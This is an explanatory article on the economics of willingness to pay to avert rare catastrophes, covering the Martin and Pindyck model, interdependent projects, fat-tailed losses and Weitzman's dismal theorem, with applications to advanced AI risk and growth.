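# Willingness to pay to avert rare catastrophes, applied to advanced AI

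## What does willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe measure?

Willingness to pay (WTP) to avert a catastrophe is the largest share of its consumption that a society would give up, now and in every later year, to remove the risk of that catastrophe. Economists use it to compare pandemics, nuclear terrorism, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a project's benefits with its cost. Money values work well enough for a dam or a road, because the economy is about as rich with the project as without it. A global disaster changes how rich everyone is, and a dollar is worth more to people after the disaster than before. The analysis therefore has to start from how consumption affects people's welfare.

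This section works through a model by Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck of MIT. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), they asked which of several possible disasters a society should pay to prevent. A few years earlier, Martin Weitzman had argued that the chance of extreme losses can dominate such calculations. Charles Jones of Stanford later applied similar tools to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where he asked how much risk of human extinction faster economic growth could justify.

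### Consumption, utility and risk aversion

Consumption here means everything people use up in a year, including food and medical care, averaged over the population. Utility is a number that measures how much good a given level of consumption does. Economists assume that each extra unit of consumption does less good than the one before it, and they call this diminishing marginal utility. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) illustrates it with a fourth flat-screen television and a third iPhone.

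The usual formula is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1

Risk aversion, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At consumption c, one more unit is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption cuts that value to a half when γ = 1, a quarter when γ = 2 and an eighth when γ = 3. The table shows how much utility each successive doubling adds, starting from a consumption level of 1. An entry of 0.50 means that the doubling does as much good as a 50% rise from the starting level would if extra consumption never lost value.

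| γ | from 1 to 2 | from 2 to 4 | from 4 to 8 | all possible growth from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.50 |

At γ = 1, doubling consumption adds as much utility for a rich society as for a poor one. When γ is greater than 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. At γ = 3, the first doubling provides three quarters of all the utility that growth can ever add.

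The name "risk aversion" comes from gambles. If a bet will either double or halve a person's consumption permanently, the lowest chance of doubling they will accept is 50% if their γ is 1, two-thirds if it is 2, and 80% if it is 3. Martin and Pindyck note that work in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5, or even higher.

Catastrophes may lie decades away, so the models also need a way to add up welfare across years. The time preference rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight on future welfare falls. At ρ = 2%, welfare 35 years from now counts half as much as welfare today. Growth also lowers the weight of future consumption, because gaining or losing a unit matters less to richer people. Estimates of ρ in macroeconomics and finance run from about 2% to 5%, while some economists, including Nicholas Stern, hold on ethical grounds that it should be zero. Martin and Pindyck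 treat both ρ and γ as policymakers' choices, with no single correct value for either.

### The share that leaves society indifferent

In *Projects to Avoid Catastrophes* (Pindyck 2013), society gives up a fixed fraction of its consumption in return for a guarantee that the catastrophic fall in GDP will not happen. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the largest fraction society would give up for that guarantee. At that fraction, society is indifferent between paying to remove the risk and living with it.

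A small example from Martin and Pindyck shows the calculation. There are two dates, no time preference, and γ = 2, so utility is −1/c. Consumption today is 1, and a catastrophe is certain to cut it to one half at the later date. Utility is −1 today and −2 later, for a total of −3. If society instead gives up a share w of consumption at both dates to avoid the catastrophe, total utility is −2/(1−w). The totals match when 1−w is two thirds, so WTP is one third of consumption. The catastrophe destroys only a quarter of consumption over the two dates. Society would pay more than it would lose because the loss falls entirely on the later date, when people are poorer and each unit of consumption adds more utility.

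In Martin and Pindyck's full model, both the timing and the size of catastrophes are uncertain. Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g. Catastrophes follow a Poisson process with arrival rate λ, where λ is the average number per year and the chance of one in the coming year does not depend on how long ago the last one struck. Each catastrophe permanently multiplies consumption by a random fraction z (z = 0.8 if it destroys a fifth of consumption), and growth then resumes from the lower level.

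For γ above 1, utility is a negative number proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, so a rise in the average of C^(1−γ) is a fall in welfare. Two forces move that average. Growth shrinks it at the yearly rate (γ−1)g. Catastrophes swell it at the yearly rate

L = λ × (E[z^(1−γ)] − 1)

where E[ ] is the average over all the sizes a catastrophe might have. Time preference shrinks the weight of each later year at rate ρ. Write R = ρ + (γ−1)g for the two shrinking forces together. Adding up discounted utility over the whole future then gives

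welfare with the risk = 1/(1−γ) × 1/(R − L)

If society pays the share w and the catastrophe can no longer happen, L drops to zero and consumption is lower by the factor 1−w in every year:

welfare without the risk = (1−w)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) × 1/R

WTP is the w that makes these equal:

w = 1 − (1 − L/R)^(1/(γ−1))

When γ = 1, the same reasoning gives w = 1 − exp(−λm/ρ), where m is the average fall in the logarithm of consumption at each arrival. The formula holds only while L is smaller than R. If severe losses are common enough to push L above R, the sum of future welfare has no finite value. This can happen with fat-tailed distributions, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

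Martin and Pindyck's rough figures for a "mega-virus" illustrate the formula. They set ρ and g at 2% a year and λ at 0.02, which is roughly a 20% chance of a pandemic within ten years. The average pandemic reduces consumption by about a sixth, and with the spread they assume around that average, E[z^(1−γ)] is 1.25 when γ = 2. So L is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, R is 0.04, and w is 12.5% of consumption every year, forever. Their table gives 15.9% for the same virus because it includes the risk of six other catastrophes, which raises w.

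WTP falls from 12.5% to about 8% at ρ = 4%, and doubles to 25% at Stern's zero. As γ rises, WTP first falls and then rises. With the other inputs unchanged, it is 18% at γ = 1, 12.5% at γ = 2, just under 12% at γ = 3 and 14.5% at γ = 4. A higher γ raises L because each loss reduces welfare more, but it also raises R because losses in a richer future matter less, and over part of the range the second effect is larger. Without growth, WTP rises steadily, from 18% at γ = 1 to 25% at γ = 2 and 42% at γ = 3. So it is unsafe to assume that more risk aversion always means more willingness to pay for safety, at least where the loss is one of consumption and the future is expected to be rich.

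These percentages alone don't show whether society should act. WTP is the most that safety is worth to society, and the decision also depends on the cost. Martin and Pindyck express cost in the same units, as the permanent tax on consumption, τ, that would just pay for removing the risk. If there is only one catastrophe to consider, the rule is to act when w exceeds τ. For the virus, they take τ to be 2%, to cover systems that identify and isolate infected people and the capacity to produce a vaccine fast. They call this a best guess because they found no estimates to rely on, but WTP is 12.5%, so the true cost could be several times higher without changing the answer. If no amount of money would remove the risk, a high WTP makes no difference to the decision. With several catastrophes, comparing w with τ for each one separately can mislead, because paying to avert one leaves less consumption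 from which to pay for the next.

### Lost consumption and lost lives

The formula does not account for deaths, which are most of the harm in a pandemic. It covers only what *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) calls "destruction", a lower stream of consumption for survivors.

To price risks to life, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. The VSL summarizes what people pay for small reductions in risk, inferred from their choices between money and risk, and does not put a price on any particular person's life. U.S. federal agencies have generally used a VSL of about $10 million. The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance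 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

A common calculation in the AI literature multiplies the risk of death by the value of a statistical life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk by $10 million to estimate that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid it. That is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000), because the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger will either strike or pass within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that the payment comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year over that period. The calculation assumes that people would pay a thousand times as much to avoid a 1% risk as to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, which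 is harder to believe as the payment approaches everything a person owns.

Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to convert deaths into consumption. They find that if a statistical life is worth six times a person's lifetime consumption, a given probability of death is at least as bad as a percentage fall in consumption five times as large. Their pandemic, modeled on the Spanish flu of 1918–1919, kills 3.5% of the population on average. Multiplying by five gives a 17.5% drop in consumption, which they round to the one-sixth drop used above.

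The conversion does not work for extinction. CRRA utility with γ of 1 or more falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so treating extinction as a 100% loss of consumption would make society willing to give up almost all its consumption to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Models of extinction instead assign a separate utility to death, and their results depend heavily on how they do so.

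### Risks that recur and risks that come once

Much of the 12.5% WTP to avert the mega-virus arises because it can strike repeatedly. If it could strike only once, today, with a 20% chance and the same distribution of losses, then at γ = 2 the risk would make average utility worse by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.05. Society would give up 1 − 1/1.05 of its consumption, a little under 5%, to avoid it. The WTP to avert the recurring virus is more than twice as large, although its chance of striking in any one decade is about the same.

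Extinction can happen only once, but the risk of it can be yearly or one-time, and confusing the two leads to large errors. Jones (2023) models both. In one model, each year of using advanced AI carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, which adds up to a one-in-three chance over 40 years. In the other, the whole risk falls at the moment of adoption, so a 1% risk is 1% in total.

### When the danger also brings the growth

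Preventing a pandemic costs only the taxes that pay for laboratories and airport screening, because a pandemic has no benefits to give up. AI is unusual because the technology that carries the risk also promises growth. Jones adds that an AI capable enough to transform living standards is probably also the kind most likely to be able to destroy humanity. Society can spend on mitigation to try to lower the risk while development continues, or it can slow or decline the technology and give up some or all of that growth.

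WTP can also be stated as the largest cut in the growth rate that society would accept, as a referee suggested to Martin and Pindyck. In the virus example with γ = 2, that cut is half a percentage point, because growth of 1.5% a year without the virus gives the same welfare as 2% with it. Martin and Pindyck instead stated WTP as a cut in the level of consumption, since they thought it much less reasonable to model the cost of averting catastrophes as slower growth. This objection is much weaker for AI, where the cost may in fact be slower growth.

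Jones supposes that AI could raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Consumption would then double in about 7 years instead of about 35. If γ is 3, that first doubling provides three quarters of all the utility that growth can ever add. A society that rejects the technology would still double its consumption, but about 28 years later.

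## Should society avert every catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost?

A society facing several catastrophes may approve too many projects if it checks one by one whether its willingness to pay (WTP) to avert each catastrophe exceeds the cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck show that a society may do best to avert only three of five catastrophes even though all five pass this test. The best three are not necessarily those with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

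Economists often apply this test to very large threats one at a time. For example, they estimate a "social cost of carbon" by adding up the harm from climate change without considering pandemics or nuclear terrorism. According to MIT Sloan, Pindyck said in a conference talk in Chile that economists could not do the same for every other major threat.

### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

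In the previous section's two-date example, society would pay a third of its consumption to avoid a single catastrophe. Now suppose two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date, each of which halves consumption. As before, there is no time preference and γ = 2, so utility is −1/c. If society does nothing, consumption is 1 today and 1/4 at the later date, so total utility is −1 − 4 = −5.

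If society gives up a share w of its consumption at both dates to avert one of the catastrophes, later consumption is a half rather than a quarter, and total utility is −3/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. If society averts both, total utility is −2/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 60%.

The willingness to pay (WTP) to avert a catastrophe rises from 33% to 40% when another one also threatens. Martin and Pindyck call the other threats background risk. A second catastrophe leaves people poorer at the later date, so each unit of consumption saved then adds more utility. The WTP to avert both is 60%, less than the 80% sum of the two 40% figures. The WTP to avert several catastrophes cannot in general equal the sum of the separate WTPs, because with enough catastrophes that sum would exceed everything society has.

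Suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to avert. Both projects pass the ordinary test, because the WTP to avert each is 40%. Averting neither gives a utility of −5, averting one gives −3/0.65, or −4.62, and averting both gives −2/0.65², or −4.73. Society does best by averting exactly one, and it doesn't matter which because they are identical. Once one is averted, it is no longer a background risk, so the WTP to avert the other falls back to 33%, below the 35% cost.

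### Why benefits add and costs multiply

The full model has any number of catastrophes. Each type has its own arrival rate and its own range of losses, and each can strike repeatedly. As before, R combines time preference and growth, and L is the yearly rate at which catastrophes make average utility worse. With several independent catastrophes, each contributes its own amount, and L is the sum:

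L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N

Welfare is still 1/(1−γ) × 1/(R − L). If society removes a set S of the catastrophes, R − L rises by the sum of their contributions, L_S. The WTP for the whole set, w_S, is the share that leaves welfare unchanged, so

(1 − w_S)^(1−γ) = 1 + L_S/(R − L)

Martin and Pindyck define the benefit of a project in utility terms as B = (1−w)^(1−γ) − 1. This is the proportion by which utility would worsen if consumption fell by the share w. The equation above then becomes B_S = L_S/(R − L). Because the L's add, the B's add as well, and this is their Result 1. (The two-date example does not obey it exactly, because there both losses are certain to hit the same date and compound.)

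They treat the cost of each project the same way. If a permanent consumption tax τ pays for the project, the tax worsens utility by the proportion K = (1−τ)^(1−γ) − 1. Each tax applies to the consumption left after the others, so two 20% taxes leave 64% of consumption, and the factors 1+K multiply. At γ = 2, one 20% tax has a K of 0.25, and two together have a K of 1.25² − 1 ≈ 0.56.

After society has averted the set S and paid for it, welfare equals its original value times Π(1+K)/(1+ΣB), where Π means the product over the projects in the set and Σ the sum. When γ is above 1 this welfare is a negative number, so society wants the multiplier to be as small as possible. It should therefore choose the set that maximizes

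(1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K)

This is Result 2, which Martin and Pindyck summarize as "benefits add, costs multiply". Doing nothing gives a score of 1. At γ = 2, a score of 1.3 means the projects leave society as well off as a permanent 30% rise in consumption would.

When there are few projects and all are small, the product is close to a sum, so the score rises with every project whose B exceeds its K, which is the ordinary test. That test can fail when there are many projects, even if each is small. Suppose there are many identical catastrophes, each with a WTP of 2% and a cost of 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck find that society should avert 17 of them at γ = 2, nine at γ = 3 and six at γ = 4. If society averted 200 of them, the taxes would leave it about 5% of its consumption.

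### The hurdle rate

The score also gives a test for adding one more project. Suppose society is going to avert catastrophe 1 and is considering catastrophe 2. Averting only catastrophe 1 scores (1+B₁)/(1+K₁). Averting both scores (1+B₁+B₂)/((1+K₁)(1+K₂)). The score for both is higher when

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

If catastrophe 2 were the only project, its benefit-cost ratio would have to exceed 1. If society also averts catastrophe 1, the ratio must exceed 1 + B₁, which Martin and Pindyck call the hurdle rate. With more projects, the hurdle for each one is 1 plus the benefits of all the others that society will carry out. For the identical small catastrophes at γ = 2, B/K is 1.34 and each one averted raises the hurdle for the next by 0.02, so the eighteenth is not worth averting.

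In a larger example, γ is 3 and the costs are 20% for catastrophe 1 and 10% for catastrophe 2. The WTPs are 60% and 20%, so each exceeds its cost. But B₁ is 5.25, so the hurdle for also averting catastrophe 2 is 6.25, and B₂/K₂ is only 2.4. Averting catastrophe 1 reduces society's WTP to avert catastrophe 2 from 20% to about 4%, well below the 10% cost.

The hurdle arises because averting catastrophe 1 makes the future richer, and when γ is above 1, losses in a richer future matter less. Faster growth has the same effect, which is why it halved the WTP to avert the mega-virus at γ = 2. Martin and Pindyck instead explain the hurdle through lost consumption. They argue that a society that gives up as much as w₁ has less left, so another tax hurts more. But the actual cost of averting catastrophe 1 does not appear in the condition, because each tax takes a proportion of consumption, and under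 CRRA utility a society that is poorer by a fixed proportion will still make the same proportional sacrifices.

Many small projects can also crowd out a large one. Suppose γ is 4 and there are many small catastrophes, each with a WTP of 1% and a cost of 0.5%. Under the condition Martin and Pindyck derive for this case, a large catastrophe that costs 5% to avert is worth averting only if its WTP is above about 8.7%. If the small ones cost 0.25% each, the threshold rises to 15%. The small projects are a cheap way to make the future safer, and doing them reduces the benefit of the large one.

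### Why choosing one project at a time fails

Martin and Pindyck call it "intuitive and plausible—and wrong" to apply the hurdle to the most valuable project first and then to the others in turn. In their example, the WTP to avert one large catastrophe is 50%, and averting it costs a third of consumption. The WTP to avert each of two smaller ones is 37.5%, and averting each costs 20%. With γ = 2, the large one has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and each smaller one has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

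| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| Large | 1.33 |
| Large and one smaller | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the large one. If it started there, it would add one of the smaller ones and then stop, with a score of 1.39. It would do better to avert only the two smaller ones. Averting both costs 36% of consumption, not much more than averting the large one, and their combined benefit is 1.2, compared with 1 for the large one.

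Ranking by B/K would have given the right answer here, since the ratio is 2.4 for each smaller catastrophe and 2 for the large one, but it fails in other cases. In another of their examples, one catastrophe has B = 8 and K = 0.4, a ratio of 20, and a second has B = 36 and K = 4, a ratio of 9. Averting only the second scores 7.4, while averting only the first scores 6.4, as does averting both.

Some general statements do hold:

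- Society should never avert a catastrophe whose WTP is no higher than its cost.
- If at least one catastrophe passes the ordinary test, society should avert something, though not necessarily that one.
- If a catastrophe belongs in the best set, then so does any other with a higher WTP and a lower cost.

Beyond these, the only reliable method is to compare every possible combination. N catastrophes have 2^N combinations, so seven have 128, which a computer can check instantly. But the best combination can change in ways that are hard to anticipate. Martin and Pindyck varied γ for eight catastrophes with random WTPs and costs of up to 50%, including a "doomsday" catastrophe with a very high WTP and a high cost. Society should avert doomsday when γ is between 1.5 and 2.8, not avert it when γ is between 2.9 and 4.6, and avert only doomsday when γ is higher. Martin and Pindyck prove that when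 γ is high enough, it is always best to avert exactly one catastrophe, the one with the largest ratio of 1−τ to 1−w.

### Log utility

The ordinary test comes back when γ = 1, so that utility is log c. A fall of 10% in consumption then does the same harm to a rich society as to a poor one, so other catastrophes have no influence on what it is worth to avert this one. In the formula from the previous section, log(1−w) is −λm/ρ, which contains nothing about any other threat. The log terms for several catastrophes add up, and so do the logs of 1−τ for their costs. The total gain in utility from a set of projects is then proportional to

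Σ log[(1−τ)/(1−w)]

Each project adds to this sum if its WTP exceeds its cost and subtracts from it otherwise, whatever else society does (Result 5). Background risk raises WTP if γ is above 1, lowers it if γ is below 1, and has no effect if γ = 1. Other catastrophes leave less consumption for this one to destroy, but they also make each remaining unit more valuable, and these two effects cancel at γ = 1.

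So the result matters more the further γ is from 1. At the values of 2 to 5 used in finance and macroeconomics, it would be important for large threats, but at 1.1 it would hardly matter.

### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck illustrated the rule with seven threats, setting ρ and g both to 2% a year. They stress that the numbers are rough. The table gives their inputs and results. Each WTP takes the other six threats into account.

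| Catastrophe | Arrivals per year (λ) | Average loss of consumption | Cost (τ) | WTP, γ = 2 | Avert? | WTP, γ = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
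| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |
| All seven | | | | 33.9% | | 44.2% | |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary cost-benefit test at both values of γ. At γ = 2, however, society should avert only five of them, leaving out climate and earthquakes. Once it has averted the other five, its WTP to avert a climate catastrophe falls from 4.8% to 3.4%, below the 4% cost, and its WTP to avert earthquakes falls from 1.1% to 0.8%.

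At γ = 4, it becomes optimal to avert a climate catastrophe and is no longer optimal to avert bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given year but would be severe, and a higher γ gives more weight to severe losses. WTP is almost the same for climate and bioterrorism at γ = 2, but at γ = 4 it is more than twice as large for climate. The hurdle for other projects also rises steeply. At γ = 4 the mega-virus alone has a B of 2.03, so every other project needs a benefit-cost ratio above 3.

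Using the ordinary test here would be a mistake, but it would cause a fairly small loss. At γ = 2, averting all seven catastrophes costs 15.8% of consumption and scores 1.273, while averting the best five costs 11.4% and scores 1.285. The difference in scores is equivalent to about 0.9% of consumption a year. At γ = 4, the difference is equivalent to about 1.9%. In both cases, most of the gain comes from averting the mega-virus and a few other threats, which nearly any sensible rule would select.

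Small changes in the cost estimates would change which of the remaining threats are worth averting. At γ = 4, storms would be among them if averting them cost 1.96% of consumption instead of 2%. At γ = 2, climate would be among them at a cost below 3.4%, instead of the assumed 4%. Martin and Pindyck got the 4% by doubling the midpoint of estimates of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, which range from 1% to 3% of GDP. They based the likelihood of a climate catastrophe on the pessimistic end of a range of scientific estimates, which gave a 20% chance over the next 50 or 60 years.

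The figures for terrorism have even less evidence behind them. Graham Allison put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in the United States at about 50% over ten years, while others put it at around 5%. Martin and Pindyck averaged the two arrival rates, rounded the result to 0.04, and assumed that a bioterrorist attack was equally likely. For nuclear terrorism, they counted a million deaths as a 1.5% loss of consumption, using the conversion described in the previous section, and added a 4% fall in GDP. The 3% cost would pay for more surveillance and for inspecting every shipping container that enters the country.

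There is much more data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but the average loss is still uncertain. Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues studied disasters in 196 countries and found that only the most severe 1% had a statistically significant effect on GDP ten years later. Martin and Pindyck nevertheless assumed an average permanent loss of 1%, because smaller disasters also seemed to reduce GDP, though not significantly. That assumption is why floods have a higher WTP than climate at γ = 2. If most economies recover fully from a flood, the figure of 6.1% is far too high. The inputs also describe different societies. The arrival rate for floods is the average for a single country, while the deaths from nuclear terrorism are a share of the U.S. population.

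Martin and Pindyck also varied γ and ρ together. Society should avert all seven catastrophes only when both are low, and the best set changes many times as they rise. The most robust finding in this exercise is that the mega-virus belongs to the best set at every combination they show for which the model gives a finite answer. The next section covers the combinations for which it doesn't.

### Reducing a risk without removing it

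Governments can rarely eliminate a threat, so Martin and Pindyck also allow projects that only make it less likely. Suppose a policy prevents a proportion p of a catastrophe's arrivals. They treat those arrivals as a separate catastrophe that society can avert, and the rest as one that it cannot. The policy removes a proportion p of the catastrophe's L, so its benefit is p × B (Result 6) and the same rule applies.

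Halving a risk is worth more than half as much as removing it. For the mega-virus at γ = 4, removing the threat has a B of 2.03 and a WTP of 30.9%, while halving it has a B of 1.015 and a WTP of 20.8%. The first reductions in a risk are worth the most because they apply when the future is most dangerous.

Suppose society can choose how far to reduce each risk, and that costs compound in the same way as the taxes, so that removing a risk in two halves costs the same as removing it all at once. Society can then rank catastrophes by B/log(1+K). It should fully avert those whose ratio is above the hurdle, ignore those below it, and partly avert at most one, unless two ratios are equal. In the example with one large and two smaller catastrophes, it should avert both smaller ones and remove about 27% of the large risk.

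So the odd results about ordering arise because the projects were all-or-nothing. But the hurdle remains even when society can reduce every risk by any amount. Martin and Pindyck find that society should still stop reducing risks sooner than it would if it judged each one separately.

### Events that strike once, build up or trigger each other

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, can recur, and don't affect one another. These assumptions keep the WTP constant over time and allow the L's to be added together. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that a climate catastrophe might reasonably be expected to happen only once and that its likelihood probably rises over time.

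The assumption that a catastrophe can recur matters much more for the mega-virus than for climate. With the table's inputs at γ = 2, and with no other threats, the WTP to avert a climate catastrophe is 3.3% if it can recur and 2.9% if it can strike only once, because the event is so rare that a repeat adds little. For the mega-virus, the figures are 12.5% and 7.7%, although recurrence is also more realistic there.

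A rate that rises over time is harder to deal with, because it may depend on what society does. In *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2016) object that the original model treats prevention as a single, one-time decision, whereas societies can spread their efforts over many years. In their model, the chance of a catastrophe depends on a stock, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which grows with emissions and decays naturally. Society decides each year how much of its income to spend on cutting emissions. Income is constant and γ is 2. They find that in the long run society should eliminate the threat, reduce it partly or ignore it, depending on the damage, the time preference rate, how strongly the stock affects the risk and how quickly the stock decays.

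The rate of decay can reverse a decision. Suppose that the climate threat in the table comes from such a stock, which produces the yearly risk of 0.4% if nobody cuts emissions, and that ending emissions costs 4% of income. With ρ at 2% and no growth, the WTP to remove the threat immediately would be 6.7%, so society should pay. But cutting emissions lowers the risk only slowly, while the cost begins at once. If the stock decays by less than about 2.4% a year, the conditions that Tsur and Zemel derive imply no cuts. Between about 2.4% and 3.3%, society should cut emissions partly, and above that it should end them.

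Tsur and Zemel's model agrees with Martin and Pindyck's about background risk, at least when society can do nothing about the other threats. An unavoidable threat with a constant yearly probability affects the long-run policy in the same way as a lower time preference rate, so it makes society more willing to cut emissions. When society can reduce several threats, spending on one leaves less income for reducing the others. Tsur and Zemel find that the best policy for several identical threats may differ markedly from the policy for one.

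Aurland-Bredesen (2017), in *Averting catastrophes in a more complex world*, also lets the likelihood of a catastrophe increase with time, to represent threats that accumulate or have tipping points. She adds limits on costs and risk and allows policies to help or hinder one another. Each of these changes alters WTP and the set of catastrophes society should avert. Like Tsur and Zemel, she does not dispute that large projects depend on each other, but she disagrees with the original model about which other features of the world a government must know before it can choose.

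Martin and Pindyck can handle one kind of dependence between projects. If a single policy would stop both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as one catastrophe, adding the benefits and counting the cost once. At γ = 4, bioterrorism isn't worth a separate 3% of consumption. But if the surveillance and inspections that stop nuclear terrorism also stopped bioterrorism at no extra cost, society would gain both benefits. The model can't easily handle a catastrophe that makes others more likely for years afterwards, such as a pandemic that raises the risk of war. The L's would then no longer add, and averting the pandemic would be worth more than the table shows.

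### Costs in consumption or in growth

The main result depends most on the assumption about costs. Martin and Pindyck assume that each project takes a share of the consumption left after the others. If the shares added up instead, averting all seven catastrophes would cost 17% of consumption rather than 15.8%, and averting several at once would be even less attractive. Their assumption is therefore the more cautious one for arguing that society shouldn't avert every catastrophe.

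A different change removes the interdependence altogether. They concede in a footnote that if benefits and costs both affect the growth rate of consumption rather than its level, the problem separates and the ordinary test applies. To see why, suppose that averting catastrophe i lowers growth by x_i a year. Averting it increases R − L by L_i, and the slower growth reduces R − L by (γ−1)x_i. Society gains if

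L_i > (γ−1) × x_i

This condition involves no other catastrophe, so at γ = 2 society would give up half a percentage point of growth to avert the mega-virus whether it averts all six of the other threats or none of them. At γ = 4, it would give up one percentage point.

Economists usually treat costs as a share of consumption, which suits most of the seven threats. Container inspections, vaccine factories and stronger buildings use up some of each year's output, but there is no obvious reason they would permanently slow growth. For rules that hold back research or investment, slower growth is part of the cost. When slower growth is a project's whole cost, background risk is no reason to require more than the ordinary cost-benefit test does, even at a high γ.

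## Does the chance of extreme losses make willingness to pay unlimited?

Willingness to pay (WTP) to avert a catastrophe reaches 100% of consumption when extreme losses are likely enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that past data can never rule out such extremes, and he called his result the dismal theorem. WTP falls below 100% once the worst outcome has a finite value, but it may then depend heavily on that value. For human extinction, that value matters more than how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger.

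### How a slightly fatter tail changes WTP

The effect already appears in the formula that Martin and Pindyck use for a single recurring catastrophe:

w = 1 − (1 − L/R)^(1/(γ−1))

WTP reaches 100% when L, the yearly harm from catastrophes, rises to equal R, which combines time preference and growth.

Take their climate catastrophe on its own, without the other six threats. It strikes with a probability of 0.4% a year, growth and time preference are both 2%, and γ is 4, so R is 8%. Martin and Pindyck assume that the fraction of consumption left after a catastrophe, z, follows a power law: the probability that z is below some level x is x^β. The average loss is 1/(β+1), so β = 4 means an average loss of 20%, and a lower β means a fatter tail. At γ = 4, the average of z^(−3) is β/(β−3), and the formula becomes

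w = 1 − (1 − 0.15/(β−3))^(1/3)

The table applies this formula to several values of β. The results are new arithmetic and do not appear in their paper.

| β | Average loss | Chance that a catastrophe destroys over 90% of consumption | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.010% | 5.3% |
| 3.5 | 22.2% | 0.032% | 11.2% |
| 3.25 | 23.5% | 0.056% | 26.3% |
| 3.16 | 24.0% | 0.069% | 60.3% |
| 3.15 | 24.1% | 0.071% | 100% |

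When the average loss rises from 20% to about 24%, willingness to pay rises from about 5% of consumption to all of it. No evidence could distinguish between those two averages for a catastrophe that has never happened. Martin and Pindyck point out that published assessments of the climate loss vary widely.

The jump comes from the most extreme losses. At γ = 4, a catastrophe that leaves 1% of consumption makes utility a million times worse. When β is 3.15, half of the average of z^(−3) comes from catastrophes that destroy more than 99% of consumption. Only about one catastrophe in two million is that severe, so if catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.4% a year, one that severe occurs about every 500 million years. A simulation that drew 100,000 catastrophes would have about a 5% chance of including one. Weitzman warned that simulations of climate policy can go wrong this way, because nearly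 every run is mild and the average depends on extreme outcomes that the runs miss.

High risk aversion is essential to this example. At γ = 2, the same change in β raises WTP only from 3.3% to 4.7%.

### Why limited data leave a fat tail

In the example above, someone has to choose β. Weitzman wanted to show that a fat tail arises even when nobody assumes one. His model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and Y is the logarithm of future consumption after any damage from climate change. With CRRA utility and no time preference, an extra unit of future consumption is worth e^(−γY) times as much as an extra unit today. The most that people would give up today for a guaranteed extra unit in the future is therefore the average of e^(−γY). Weitzman uses this price to measure how much the uncertainty matters.

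Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that people know its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The price is then

exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

This number is always finite, but it rises fast with the spread. If γ is 2 and μ is 1, the price is 0.22 when s is 0.5, 1 when s is 1, and about 400 when s is 2.

Now suppose people must infer s from n past observations. Before seeing any data, they give each possible value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). Weitzman chose this form because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. A large k means they considered large spreads very unlikely from the start. After they see the data, the weight on large values of s falls off as 1/s^(n+k). Each extra observation makes a large spread less plausible, but no finite number reduces its weight to zero.

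To forecast Y, people average over all the values that s might have, which gives a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. If a bell curve and a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom have the same scale, an outcome five units of that scale below the center has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under the bell curve and 1 in 3,700 under the Student-t. At ten units below, the probabilities are about 1 in 10^23 and 1 in a million.

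The price is now infinite. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power of the distance from the center. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, for any γ above zero and any amount of data. Weitzman shows that not knowing the scale of almost any distribution, not just a bell curve, has the same effect.

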